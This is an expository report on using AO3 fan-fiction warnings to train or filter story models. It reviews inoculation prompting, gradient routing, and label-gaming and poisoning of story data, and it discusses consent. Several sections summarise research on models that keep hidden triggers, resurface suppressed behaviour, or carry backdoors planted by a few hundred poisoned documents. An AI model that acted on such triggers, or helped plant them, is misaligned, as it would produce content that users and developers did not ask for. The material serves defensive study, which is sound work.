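Story services and hobbyists already train with tags. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction with AI, lets users open a story with a bracketed line listing author, title, tags and genre, the same format used to train its models. Some hobbyist story models use a simpler line listing only genres. Many anime image models were trained on Danbooru, an image board whose users tag every picture and rate how explicit it is. People who use these models type the tags they want and often list the ones they want to avoid.

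These tools are popular, which suggests that tags help people get what they ask for. That is evidence about *r*, but not much evidence about *v*. To measure *v*, a tester would have to give such a model neutral requests, with and without a "safe" tag, and count the explicit results. Genre tags are also a weak safeguard, because a story tagged "fantasy" can contain almost anything.

### Naming a trait so that the model doesn't make it a habit

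Inoculation prompting is a newer form of the same idea. The developer puts an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait before the training examples that show it, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In the experiment closest to a mixed story collection, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Trained without any instruction, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half carried the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model reliably answered in French. A developer could similarly label only the stories with abuse.

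Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general habits. The arithmetic of training supports this, because the push on the model's score for each correct token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. If a violent turn has a probability of 0.1 without a warning and 0.6 with one, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The model also ties what it does learn to the warning.

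This works only if the model can interpret the label. Tan and colleagues found that an arbitrary string of characters didn't help, and neither did a sentence that resembled the instruction but left out the bad behaviour. AO3's specific warnings should work well because they are ordinary English. The opt-out label names no theme, so it probably does little to help the model predict one.

A separate paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a simple way to choose the wording. Instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. A developer could therefore give the base model several versions of a warning, count how often each produces the theme, and train with the one that produces it most often.

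*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports on three 6.9-billion-parameter models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. A strong instruction during training cut the rate of harmful answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

But the model may also tie good traits to the instruction. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that training with a fixed prompt can make a model express wanted traits less when the prompt is absent. If the best-written stories in a collection are dark, the model might show some of their quality only when asked for dark fiction. Varying the label's wording may help, and Riché and Warncke tested rephrasing for this purpose.

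### Labelling compared with removal

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between the two methods. In six set-ups, most training examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as historical background and dangerous sports advice, and only 5% were clean. The researchers put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the mixed examples. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training, using varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait.

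The table compares this with training on clean examples alone. For the unwanted trait, 0 is the model before fine-tuning and 1 is a model trained on mixed examples without any instruction. For the wanted trait, 1 is the model trained on the large clean set.

| Training data | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait, standard prompt | Unwanted trait, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clean set | 1.00 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
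| Small clean set, repeated | 0.91 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| Small clean set plus labelled mixed examples | 0.97 | 0.045 | 0.115 |

Labelling suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as removal with the standard prompt, which only tells the model to be a helpful assistant, but let through roughly twice as much of it with a wider range of harmless prompts. This may partly explain why Korbak and colleagues got such good results from labels, since they always asked for "good" text. A story service that adds its own label to every request would be in a similar position, although its users' requests would still vary widely.

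Labelling kept more of the wanted trait than training on the small clean set did. In one set-up, nearly half the answers from the model trained repeatedly on that set failed a basic validity check. This advantage matters less to a developer with AO3 works, because the filter in the invented corpus leaves more than 700,000 works. These results favour removal if the only goal is to lower *v*, and the reason to label instead is that some users want dark fiction.

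Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested label errors. They replaced some of the clean examples with ones that showed the unwanted trait, as happens when an author leaves out a warning. They then scored the answers to harmless prompts from 0 to 100.

| Share of the clean group with the unwanted trait | Average score for the trait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 |

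The 5% row has almost the same contamination rate as the invented corpus, which has 4.9%. A model that copied its clean group would have gained at most 5 points, but these models gained 7.3, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 8.5. So 4.9% may be too low an estimate of *v*, even before counting what the base model contributes. The experiment isn't a close match, since the clean group had only 250 distinct examples and the errors were random, while authors' omissions follow patterns, such as leaving out warnings that would spoil a twist.

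Mistakenly putting clean examples under the instruction did little harm. When half of the examples under it were clean, the score for harmless prompts was 20.1, slightly lower than with perfect labels, but the trait also appeared less often when someone asked for it. On AO3, unnecessary warnings would similarly lower *r* and leave *v* about the same, so recall matters more than precision for labelling, as it does for a filter.

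### When the theme comes back

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show how a model can pass a neutral test and still misbehave. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were harmful.

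A model trained on fan fiction with its warnings may still produce the labelled content when a prompt has no warning, because it can learn to associate that content with many other features of the stories. If most of the abuse stories in a collection come from a few fandoms, for example, the name of a character from one of them might be enough to bring abuse into a gentle story. The neutral prompts in a test should therefore include names, settings and story types that are common in the labelled works.

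Prompts that resemble the training label can also trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally led it to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never gave that answer without the instruction, but they gave it nearly 100% of the time with it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the answer at substantial rates, though these varied widely between models. When the training instruction was worded differently, only prompts very close to it triggered the answer.

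A parent who types "no violence, please" could therefore make a badly trained story model write more like the stories labeled violent. Training on clean examples paired with negated instructions seems to help prevent this. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues left out either of their two kinds of negation, scores for the unwanted trait rose by 1.5 to 2 points out of 100. A developer could add such examples by putting lines such as "This story contains no abuse" before some of the clean stories, preferably ones that people have checked. "Warnings: none" is a poor choice if it is the only wording used in training.

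Training with warnings may work less well on stories by human authors than on text the model wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Fan fiction is also text that the model didn't write, but nobody seems to have made this comparison with fiction.

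Developers cannot test every possible prompt, but some are more worth testing than others. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal representation of it is closer to that of the training instruction. A developer with access to those representations could rank thousands of ordinary story requests by their similarity to the warning labels and test the closest first.

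### The label as a switch

The main objection to conditional training is that it teaches the model labels that users can then use to request harmful content. If the model has learned that "Warnings: rape/non-con" comes before a rape scene, anyone can ask for one by typing those words. Filtering out the tagged stories doesn't teach the model this link, although a determined user may still get the scene from what the base model already knows.

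For adult fiction, letting readers switch a theme on is largely the purpose of this training. A reader who types the warning has asked for the theme, so the result counts towards *r*. This argument is convincing for a service whose users are adults, but much less so for one that also serves children, or for a company that has promised never to produce the content.

Such a service could use a label that users can't activate themselves. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that learned hazardous scientific knowledge behind a special token. The company's server writes the token at the start of the model's reply, and the model refuses if a user pastes the token into a request. A story service could add its adult label in the same way, after checking a user's age and settings. This protection disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone running the model can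 then add the label to the start of a reply.

A new token has no meaning, so the developer has to teach it one. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) did this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in the unwanted trait, then used the token as the training label and deleted it before release. In their main tests, on three models with about 30 billion parameters, models trained with an ordinary English label gave harmful answers 12% to 32% of the time when that label was typed in, compared with at most 8% for models trained with the deleted token and given the same English words.

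The method failed on harassment, the tested trait that is probably closest to abuse in fiction. Prompts that asked for harassment got average scores of 41 to 54 out of 100, compared with about 25 after training with the English label. In two of the three models, someone with access to the weights could also find strings that brought back part of the trait.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues taught a model what a token meant by training it on 300 million tokens of documents about that token. The rate of risky advice after later training fell from 49% to 21%, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better, and prompts similar to the training ones still raised the rate. For most developers of story models, plain English labels added by the server seem the better starting point.

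### Using stories whose labels are uncertain

Conditional training requires a label for every story, even when nobody knows what the story contains, whereas gradient routing can leave such stories unlabeled. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic method, in which the developer controls what part of a network each training example can change. The developer routes updates from the unwanted material to a reserved part of the network and deletes that part after training.

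Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with three groups of data, which fit AO3's labels quite well:

| Group | Possible AO3 works | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Works with a warning for the theme | They change only the reserved part |
| Uncertain | Opt-out works, and works without a warning that nobody has checked | They can change the whole network |
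| Clean | Works without a warning that a classifier or reader has also passed | The reserved part is off, and they change the rest |

The method relies on what researchers call absorption. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in the theme, it also picks up much of what the model learns from uncertain examples containing that theme. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on short children's stories, half in English and half in Spanish. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the uncertain group. Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a few Spanish stories slipped through, while the routed model's Spanish recovered more slowly. The routed model's English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's. In a larger test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method needed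 about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

In these experiments, the missed examples went into the uncertain group, not the clean one. A developer who treated every AO3 work without a warning as clean would also train the permanent part of the network on works whose authors left out a needed warning. Spanish is also far easier to separate from English than abuse is from the rest of a story. The network may use the same parts to write a cruel father as a kind one, since both speak the same language.

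Later work has tried larger models and other kinds of content. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compared a descendant of gradient routing with filtering after removing half the labels from the training data. The descendant scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85 on a measure of how much of the unwanted ability remained, with a small loss in general performance. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to fine-tuning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. It puts the unwanted behaviour into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer can remove. Africa and Holmes found that this approach leaked less than their own method but kept less of the wanted trait on two of their three models.

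An adapter would suit a company that offers both bedtime stories and adult horror. The company could load it only for the horror, so that nothing a child typed into the bedtime product could activate it. But this hasn't been tested on fiction, and the children's version might lose some of the skill in writing conflict that the model learned from the dark stories. Comparing *v* and *r*, as in the test of a filter, would show whether it had.

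### Stories that should never get a label

Whichever of these methods a developer uses, it must first remove sexual content involving minors from the training data. Training on this content with a label would teach the model to write it on request, and the arguments in defence of adult fiction don't apply to it. Some countries' criminal laws also cover written fiction of this kind. If the developer hid the content behind a secret token or in an adapter, the model could still produce it, and the experiments on leaks show that such barriers can be unreliable.

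The "Underage Sex" warning can miss sexual stories about children, so developers should also remove any sexual story in which the characters' ages are unclear. This will remove some harmless stories about adults, but missing one about a child would be much worse.

Even after removal, the model could still write such a scene by combining what it learned about children from ordinary stories with what it learned about sex from adult ones. AI Dungeon players asked for such scenes. A service that offers the model therefore also has to block these requests and check the finished stories, including those written under "Warnings: none".

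## How the labels can be gamed, and how authors respond to AI use

Filtering and conditional training both depend on the labels authors enter when they post a story. Authors sometimes mislabel stories by mistake, but they can also choose labels for their effect. Exploitability, meaning how easily someone can change what a filter keeps, depends on how many stories that person would have to mislabel and whether AO3's rules prohibit it.

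In the invented collection of a million works, the filter leaves 824,000, of which 40,000 (4.9%) contain the theme. To raise that share to 10%, authors would have to remove the label from about 47,000 of the 160,000 works that carry it correctly, which would require many authors to act together. A small fandom is much easier to affect. If the filter leaves 1,000 works and 49 contain the theme, adding 57 unlabeled works with the theme would raise the share to 10%, and one prolific writer could post that many.

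### Reasons to mislabel

| What someone does | Who gains | What AO3's rules allow | Error in a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a warning to keep a surprise, or to reach readers who avoid the theme | The author | Allowed if the author opts out; always allowed for themes outside the four archive warnings | The theme stays in the data |
| Piles on tags to appear in more searches | The author | Allowed up to 75 tags | The filter removes harmless stories |
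| Mislabels a story to upset particular readers | The harasser | Forbidden, with possible penalties | Either |
| Mislabels stories to spoil training data | Authors who want to deter developers | Surplus warnings allowed; a required warning can give way only to the opt-out label | Either |

AO3 permits surplus warnings, so over-labelling breaks no rule. An author could put all four specific warnings on a harmless story, with the same effect as an honest surplus warning. A filter would remove the story, while under conditional training it would lower *r* slightly but hardly change *v*. This kind of sabotage is easy, but it does little to make a model write abuse that the user didn't ask for.

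Under-labelling does more damage, and much of it is also within the rules. An author can choose the opt-out label for a story with a torture scene and add only the tag "Fluff", since AO3 doesn't enforce tags beyond the ratings and warnings its terms require. If the developer keeps opt-out works, the scene enters the training data labelled as a sweet, undemanding romance. If the developer drops them, the author can only get the story past the filter by marking it No Archive Warnings Apply, which breaks a rule and may be reported by a reader. The decision about opt-out works therefore affects how easily someone can exploit the filter, as well as how much of the theme it misses by accident. Dropping opt-out works gives no such protection for emotional abuse or self-harm, which need no archive warning.

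Harassers can't use false reports to get warnings removed from someone else's story, because the committee never removes a warning. They can still mislabel their own stories so that readers who avoid a theme run into it. It is hard to say how often this happens. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so a developer can't get a list of accounts that have repeatedly mislabelled works.

### Tag lists and the cap of 75

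The best-known case of excessive tagging is *Sexy Times with Wangxian*, a story of about a million words based on the Chinese novel *Mo Dao Zu Shi*. By early 2021 it had thousands of tags, according to Fanlore's *AO3 Tag Limits*, and the list crashed the site for some users. The author updated the story often, so it kept appearing at the top of every tag its readers followed. The Geekiary's *How One Fanfic is Breaking AO3 (and Fandom)* warned that the author planned to add several large fandoms, including the Marvel films, which would have brought the story to tens of thousands more readers. For a few days, other users posted imitations with thousands of tags. The Carolinian's *When fanfiction hub AO3 “tagged” out* (2026) reports that the author eventually deleted the story.

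In August 2021, AO3 limited each work to a combined total of 75 fandom, character, relationship and additional tags. Archive warnings don't count towards the limit. AO3 said the average work had 17 tags, the most common number was 11, and fewer than 0.5% of works had more than 75. A work already over the limit keeps its tags until its author next edits it, so even a recently collected dataset may include a few works with hundreds of tags.

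AO3's cap on tags limits how many searches one story can clutter, but it may also lower a filter's recall. AO3 wanted authors to tag "the most important elements of their works", whereas a filter needs a tag for every scene that matters. Fanlore quotes an author whose explicit story had reached the limit 30,000 words into a planned 150,000, and who expected to run out of room for tags that readers need. Fanlore also includes a fan's summary of AO3's own data, which found that 2.66% of works longer than 25,000 words had 75 or more tags, at least five times the rate for the whole site. The effect on recall is probably small, though, because authors can drop jokes and near-duplicate tags before they drop a warning.

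In fan discussions of the cap, one reader described giving each tag less weight the more tags a story has. If "Car Crash" is the only additional tag, the story is probably about a car crash, but among a hundred others it might refer to an item on the news. A developer could check whether tags are less precise on heavily tagged works by auditing those works separately from works with few tags. Writers had an incentive to add tags before the cap. In arguments from 2011 and 2012 collected in Fanlore's *AO3 Tagging Policy Debate*, some readers complained about chatty tags, while others said such tags made them more likely to read a story.

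### Protest writing and poisoned data

In 2023, users of Sudowrite, a commercial writing tool that ran partly on GPT-3, noticed that it could produce details of the Omegaverse, a setting invented by fans in which people have wolf-like social and sexual roles. *New currents*, an editorial in a fan studies journal, reports that this surprised both the tool's creator and its users. Fans concluded that AI companies had trained on their stories. This inference is reasonable because the vocabulary is rare outside fan fiction, although the fan fiction archive AO3 may not have been the only source.

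Some Omegaverse writers responded to AI use with a week-long writing marathon called Knot in My Name. Good e-Reader reported that they hoped to disrupt AI generators by publishing as much as possible. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes the aim as flooding platforms with Omegaverse fiction to corrupt the systems trained on it. No one seems to have measured the marathon's effect on any model.

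The protest is unlikely to have had a large effect. *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (Keaten, 2026) reports that users created nearly 2.6 million works on AO3 in 2025, or about 50,000 a week. A marathon that produced 1,000 extra stories would add 2% to one week's uploads. The protest also relied on volume rather than false labels. If the writers tagged their stories as Omegaverse, as they normally would to reach readers, a developer could remove all of them with one search. To get past a tag filter, the writers would have had to mislabel their stories, which would have hurt their own readers first.

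A more targeted attack can still work with a small number of documents. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and that the number needed stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. In the main experiments, the poisoned documents contained an unusual trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever a prompt included the phrase.

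This does not show that a few hundred mislabelled stories would make a model write violence that nobody asked for. The trigger phrase was rare, so the rest of the training data did not weaken its link to gibberish. "No Archive Warnings Apply" is on millions of works. In the invented collection, 300 violent stories would make up 0.04% of the 725,600 works without a warning, and the other stories would train the model to associate the label with nonviolent text. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did find a clear effect from label errors, but the smallest share they tested was 5%, more than a hundred times as large.

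Rare tags are a more plausible target. If 300 stories shared an invented tag and all ended in a massacre, a model trained with authors' tags in front of each story might learn to write massacres after that tag. It would probably do so only when a user typed the tag or something close to it. A developer can remove most of this risk by training with a short list of standard labels, such as the 36 Webis categories, instead of authors' own wording. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on story tags.

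### Scraping and locked works

Authors write warnings to help readers, and readers who trust the warnings are more likely to come back. AI training gives some authors a competing reason to mislabel, hide or delete their works. The published evidence is mostly about hiding. Authors can hide a work by "locking" it so that only people with an AO3 account can see it.

The largest known wave of locking followed a scrape in spring 2025. A user called nyuuzyou posted about 12.6 million AO3 works on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* says the collection covered publicly accessible works with ID numbers up to 63.2 million and included each work's full text, rating and archive warnings. The card's summary mentions tags, but its list of fields has none for additional tags. Anyone filtering by the listed fields could look only for the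 four themes with an archive warning, and would have no label for self-harm or emotional abuse.

The news reached fans in mid-April. By 23 April, Hugging Face had cut off access in response to a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners demand the removal of copies. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, the uploader disputed the notice and put the data on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and on a personal website based in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the other stayed up. The Hugging Face page still shows 2,244 downloads in a month. Some may be repeat downloads, but the takedown probably came too late to recover every copy.

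A Tumblr user built a search engine that let authors check whether the scrape included their stories, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*. The scrape had not included locked works, so many authors locked theirs and urged others to do the same, though Fanlore doesn't include a count.

If careful taggers are more likely to lock their stories, the labels on the remaining public stories could get worse. Suppose careful and careless authors have each written half of the stories with a theme, and label 90% and 50% of them respectively. Recall is then 70%. If the careful authors lock 40% of their stories and the careless ones 10%, recall among the public stories falls to 66%, a modest loss given quite a large difference in behaviour. Locking may matter more because it changes which kinds of story remain public, for instance if authors who write explicit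 work lock more often. An audit from before the scrape would then no longer describe the public archive.

AO3's position disappointed authors who wanted a firmer stand. In a 2023 statement on AI, AO3 said that it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for abusive collection, but that blocking all scraping would also block search engines and people making backups. It makes no exceptions to these limits for researchers, but it has no policy against responsible collection. In December 2022, AO3 asked Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers train on, to stop collecting its pages, but it cannot remove works from existing data sets. AO3 advised worried authors to lock their works, and its legal committee told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of AI training sets.

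The same statement allowed works written partly or wholly with AI if they otherwise qualify as fan works, though posting many in a short time may count as spam. Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reported that writers were threatening to pull their stories in protest. Part of the anger was about Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired the OTW's legal committee. According to Unwinnable, she had said in an interview that she was excited that "AIs are reading fan fiction now".

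AI-written stories also create a problem for the labels. A person who posts dozens of generated stories may not have read them closely enough to know what needs a warning, and anyone who wants to flood a tag can now generate the stories. Many such works are probably hard to identify. Ellipsus, a company that makes writing software, argues that hostility towards AI probably leads people to hide their use of it, so readers can't filter the stories out, though it hasn't measured this. Fans who try to expose AI users may add to the pressure to hide it. The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* describes a 2026 campaign of this kind whose questionable detection methods could flag any writer.

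### The outage of October and November 2026

AO3 went offline on 29 October 2026 after what the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) called a security incident, and returned with reduced features on 15 November. In a status update of 4 December, the OTW (2026) said that the site was still degraded, with downloads available only as HTML files. The OTW had earlier said that AO3 had lost no works, though Keaten reports that the OTW couldn't rule out a breach of the user database.

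During those two weeks, readers made their own copies of the archive and shared folders of saved stories on Google Drive. *What Happened to AO3?* (Prada, 2026) reports that they also searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine so heavily that it came under strain. The saved copies keep the labels each story had when someone saved it and won't include the author's later corrections. Some authors moved to sites with other labelling systems. In *Wake Up Call* (Cole, 2026), one said they would finish a serial on the forum Space Battles and hoped to remember to add the chapters to AO3 later.

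The largest dispute was over ao3.life, a site whose creator used AI agents on 40 virtual machines to collect stories from across the internet. It offered them as e-books and AI-generated audiobooks, and charged for listening past three minutes. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) reports that the site had 126,592 users and received more than 2,000 takedown requests in the one day it was up. The creator apologised and closed it. To request removal, authors had to prove their identity by leaving a note on their AO3 profile, which was impossible while AO3 was down. One author said that the site had copied stories they had always kept locked. If so, someone with an account had probably saved them first, so locking hinders bulk scraping but doesn't stop readers from passing stories on.

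Minkel (2026) reports in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* that some writers said they would delete all their works once AO3 came back. There is no published count of how many did. Some authors had already deleted works over copying. In early 2024, several writers of romances between Draco Malfoy and Hermione Granger removed all their stories from the internet because sellers were printing and selling them, according to Minkel (2024) in *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*. However, that dispute was about printed books and involved only a small number of writers.

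To settle the question, a researcher would need a list of public work IDs from before 29 October and would have to check how many of those works no longer exist. Locked works would need a separate count, since they still exist but are visible only to logged-in users. The researcher would also have to compare the result with an ordinary month, because authors delete stories for many reasons. The total number of works on AO3 isn't enough, because users add about 7,000 works a day at the 2025 rate, so a week of new stories would hide nearly 50,000 deletions.

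### The dispute over consent

Many authors object to AI training for reasons that have little to do with money. Fans share their stories for free, and The Verge lists never charging for fan fiction and never stealing someone else's among their strongest unwritten rules. One author argues in a Hugging Face post, reproduced on Fanlore, that a writer who lets people read a story keeps the right to decide what else happens to it. The ao3.life case fits this view. The site promised authors 91% of the profits and still received thousands of removal requests, although authors may have doubted the promise or resented not being asked first.

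Some defenders of the 2025 dataset called it a matter of free access to information. One argued that the OTW had no standing to demand a takedown because it doesn't own the stories, and that individual authors could complain but would lose because the use was fair. Another said that the protest hurt only small developers, while large companies had already trained on such data without saying so. This last argument has some force as a complaint about unequal treatment, because a public dataset is easier to find and attack than a private one, but it doesn't address the objections of authors who oppose both.

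The Webis team, a group of academic researchers, collected AO3's public works without asking each author, but released only the works' ID numbers. Anyone who wants to use the corpus has to download the stories from AO3, and can no longer get those that their authors have deleted or locked. Authors can therefore withdraw their stories from later downloads, but two teams that download the corpus a year apart will have different stories, which makes their results harder to compare.

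Developers in the United States mostly rely on fair use, the part of copyright law that allows some copying without permission, especially when the copier makes something new from the original. Law professor Edward Lee tracks the lawsuits, and Lee (2025) told a Senate committee in July 2025 that 44 copyright cases against AI companies were pending. Three trial-court rulings from that year show how much depends on the facts:

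- In February, a judge rejected the defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used legal summaries owned by Thomson Reuters to build a competing research tool. The judge later let Ross take the fair-use question to an appeals court, as Copyright Alliance's *Top 10 Noteworthy Copyright Stories in April 2025* reports.
- In June, a judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.
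- In the same week, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. The judge added that authors with better evidence could win.

These rulings don't bind other courts, and appeals can overturn them. The digital-rights group EFF, which sides with the developers on fair use, writes that such cases were moving to appeals courts in 2025.

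None of the three cases was about fan fiction. Fan writers give their stories away, so they would find it harder to show lost sales. Many also lack the money or legal knowledge to sue, as Allard School of Law points out, so the absence of lawsuits does not mean they accept the practice.

Fan fiction borrows other people's characters, and AO3 (2025) says that fair use makes this legal. Critics could therefore call fan writers inconsistent for objecting when AI developers rely on fair use too. The writers can reasonably answer that the law particularly favours non-commercial uses, whereas an AI company sells its product. This answer is weaker against a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and gives it away. Even if developers clearly won in court, authors could still lock, delete or mislabel their stories.

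### What a developer can do

The simplest defence against new kinds of mislabelling is to use old labels. The Webis corpus ends in August 2021, before most authors had any reason to think about AI training. A developer with dated snapshots can also compare a work's labels over time and read the works whose warnings have disappeared. But an old snapshot contains stories that their authors have since withdrawn. A developer can take the labels from the old snapshot and keep only works that are still public, though this loses more work from the authors who care most about consent.

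Limiting how much each author can contribute makes it harder for one person to affect a small fandom. In the example with 1,000 works, a limit of five per author would let the prolific writer add five stories with the theme instead of 57, and the theme's share would rise from 4.9% to 5.4% instead of 10%, assuming the other authors stay under the limit. One person can get around the limit by opening several accounts. AO3 also lets authors post anonymously or "orphan" a work, which removes their name from it, so a developer would need a separate limit for works without a named author.

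Random audits can show whether labels have become less reliable since an event such as the 2025 scrape, if the developer separately samples works from before and after it. They are poor at finding a small, deliberate attack. If someone has planted 300 mislabelled stories among 725,600, a random sample of 3,000 has a 29% chance of including none of them, and if it included one or two, they would look like ordinary mistakes. A search for unusual tags that many stories share but only a few accounts use is more likely to find the planted stories.

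If a developer worked with an archive to get authors' consent, those authors would have little reason to sabotage their labels. Authors own the copyright in their stories, so AO3 couldn't license the whole collection itself, but an archive could ask each author to opt in. Even a low response might be enough for fine-tuning. If authors agreed for 1% of AO3's 18 million works, the developer would have 180,000 stories, or about 1.3 billion words at the average length in the Webis corpus. The authors who opted in would differ from the rest, and some fandoms might hardly appear. But the developer could ask them for details that AO3's form doesn't collect, such as which chapter contains a violent scene and whether the story shows the violence or only mentions it.
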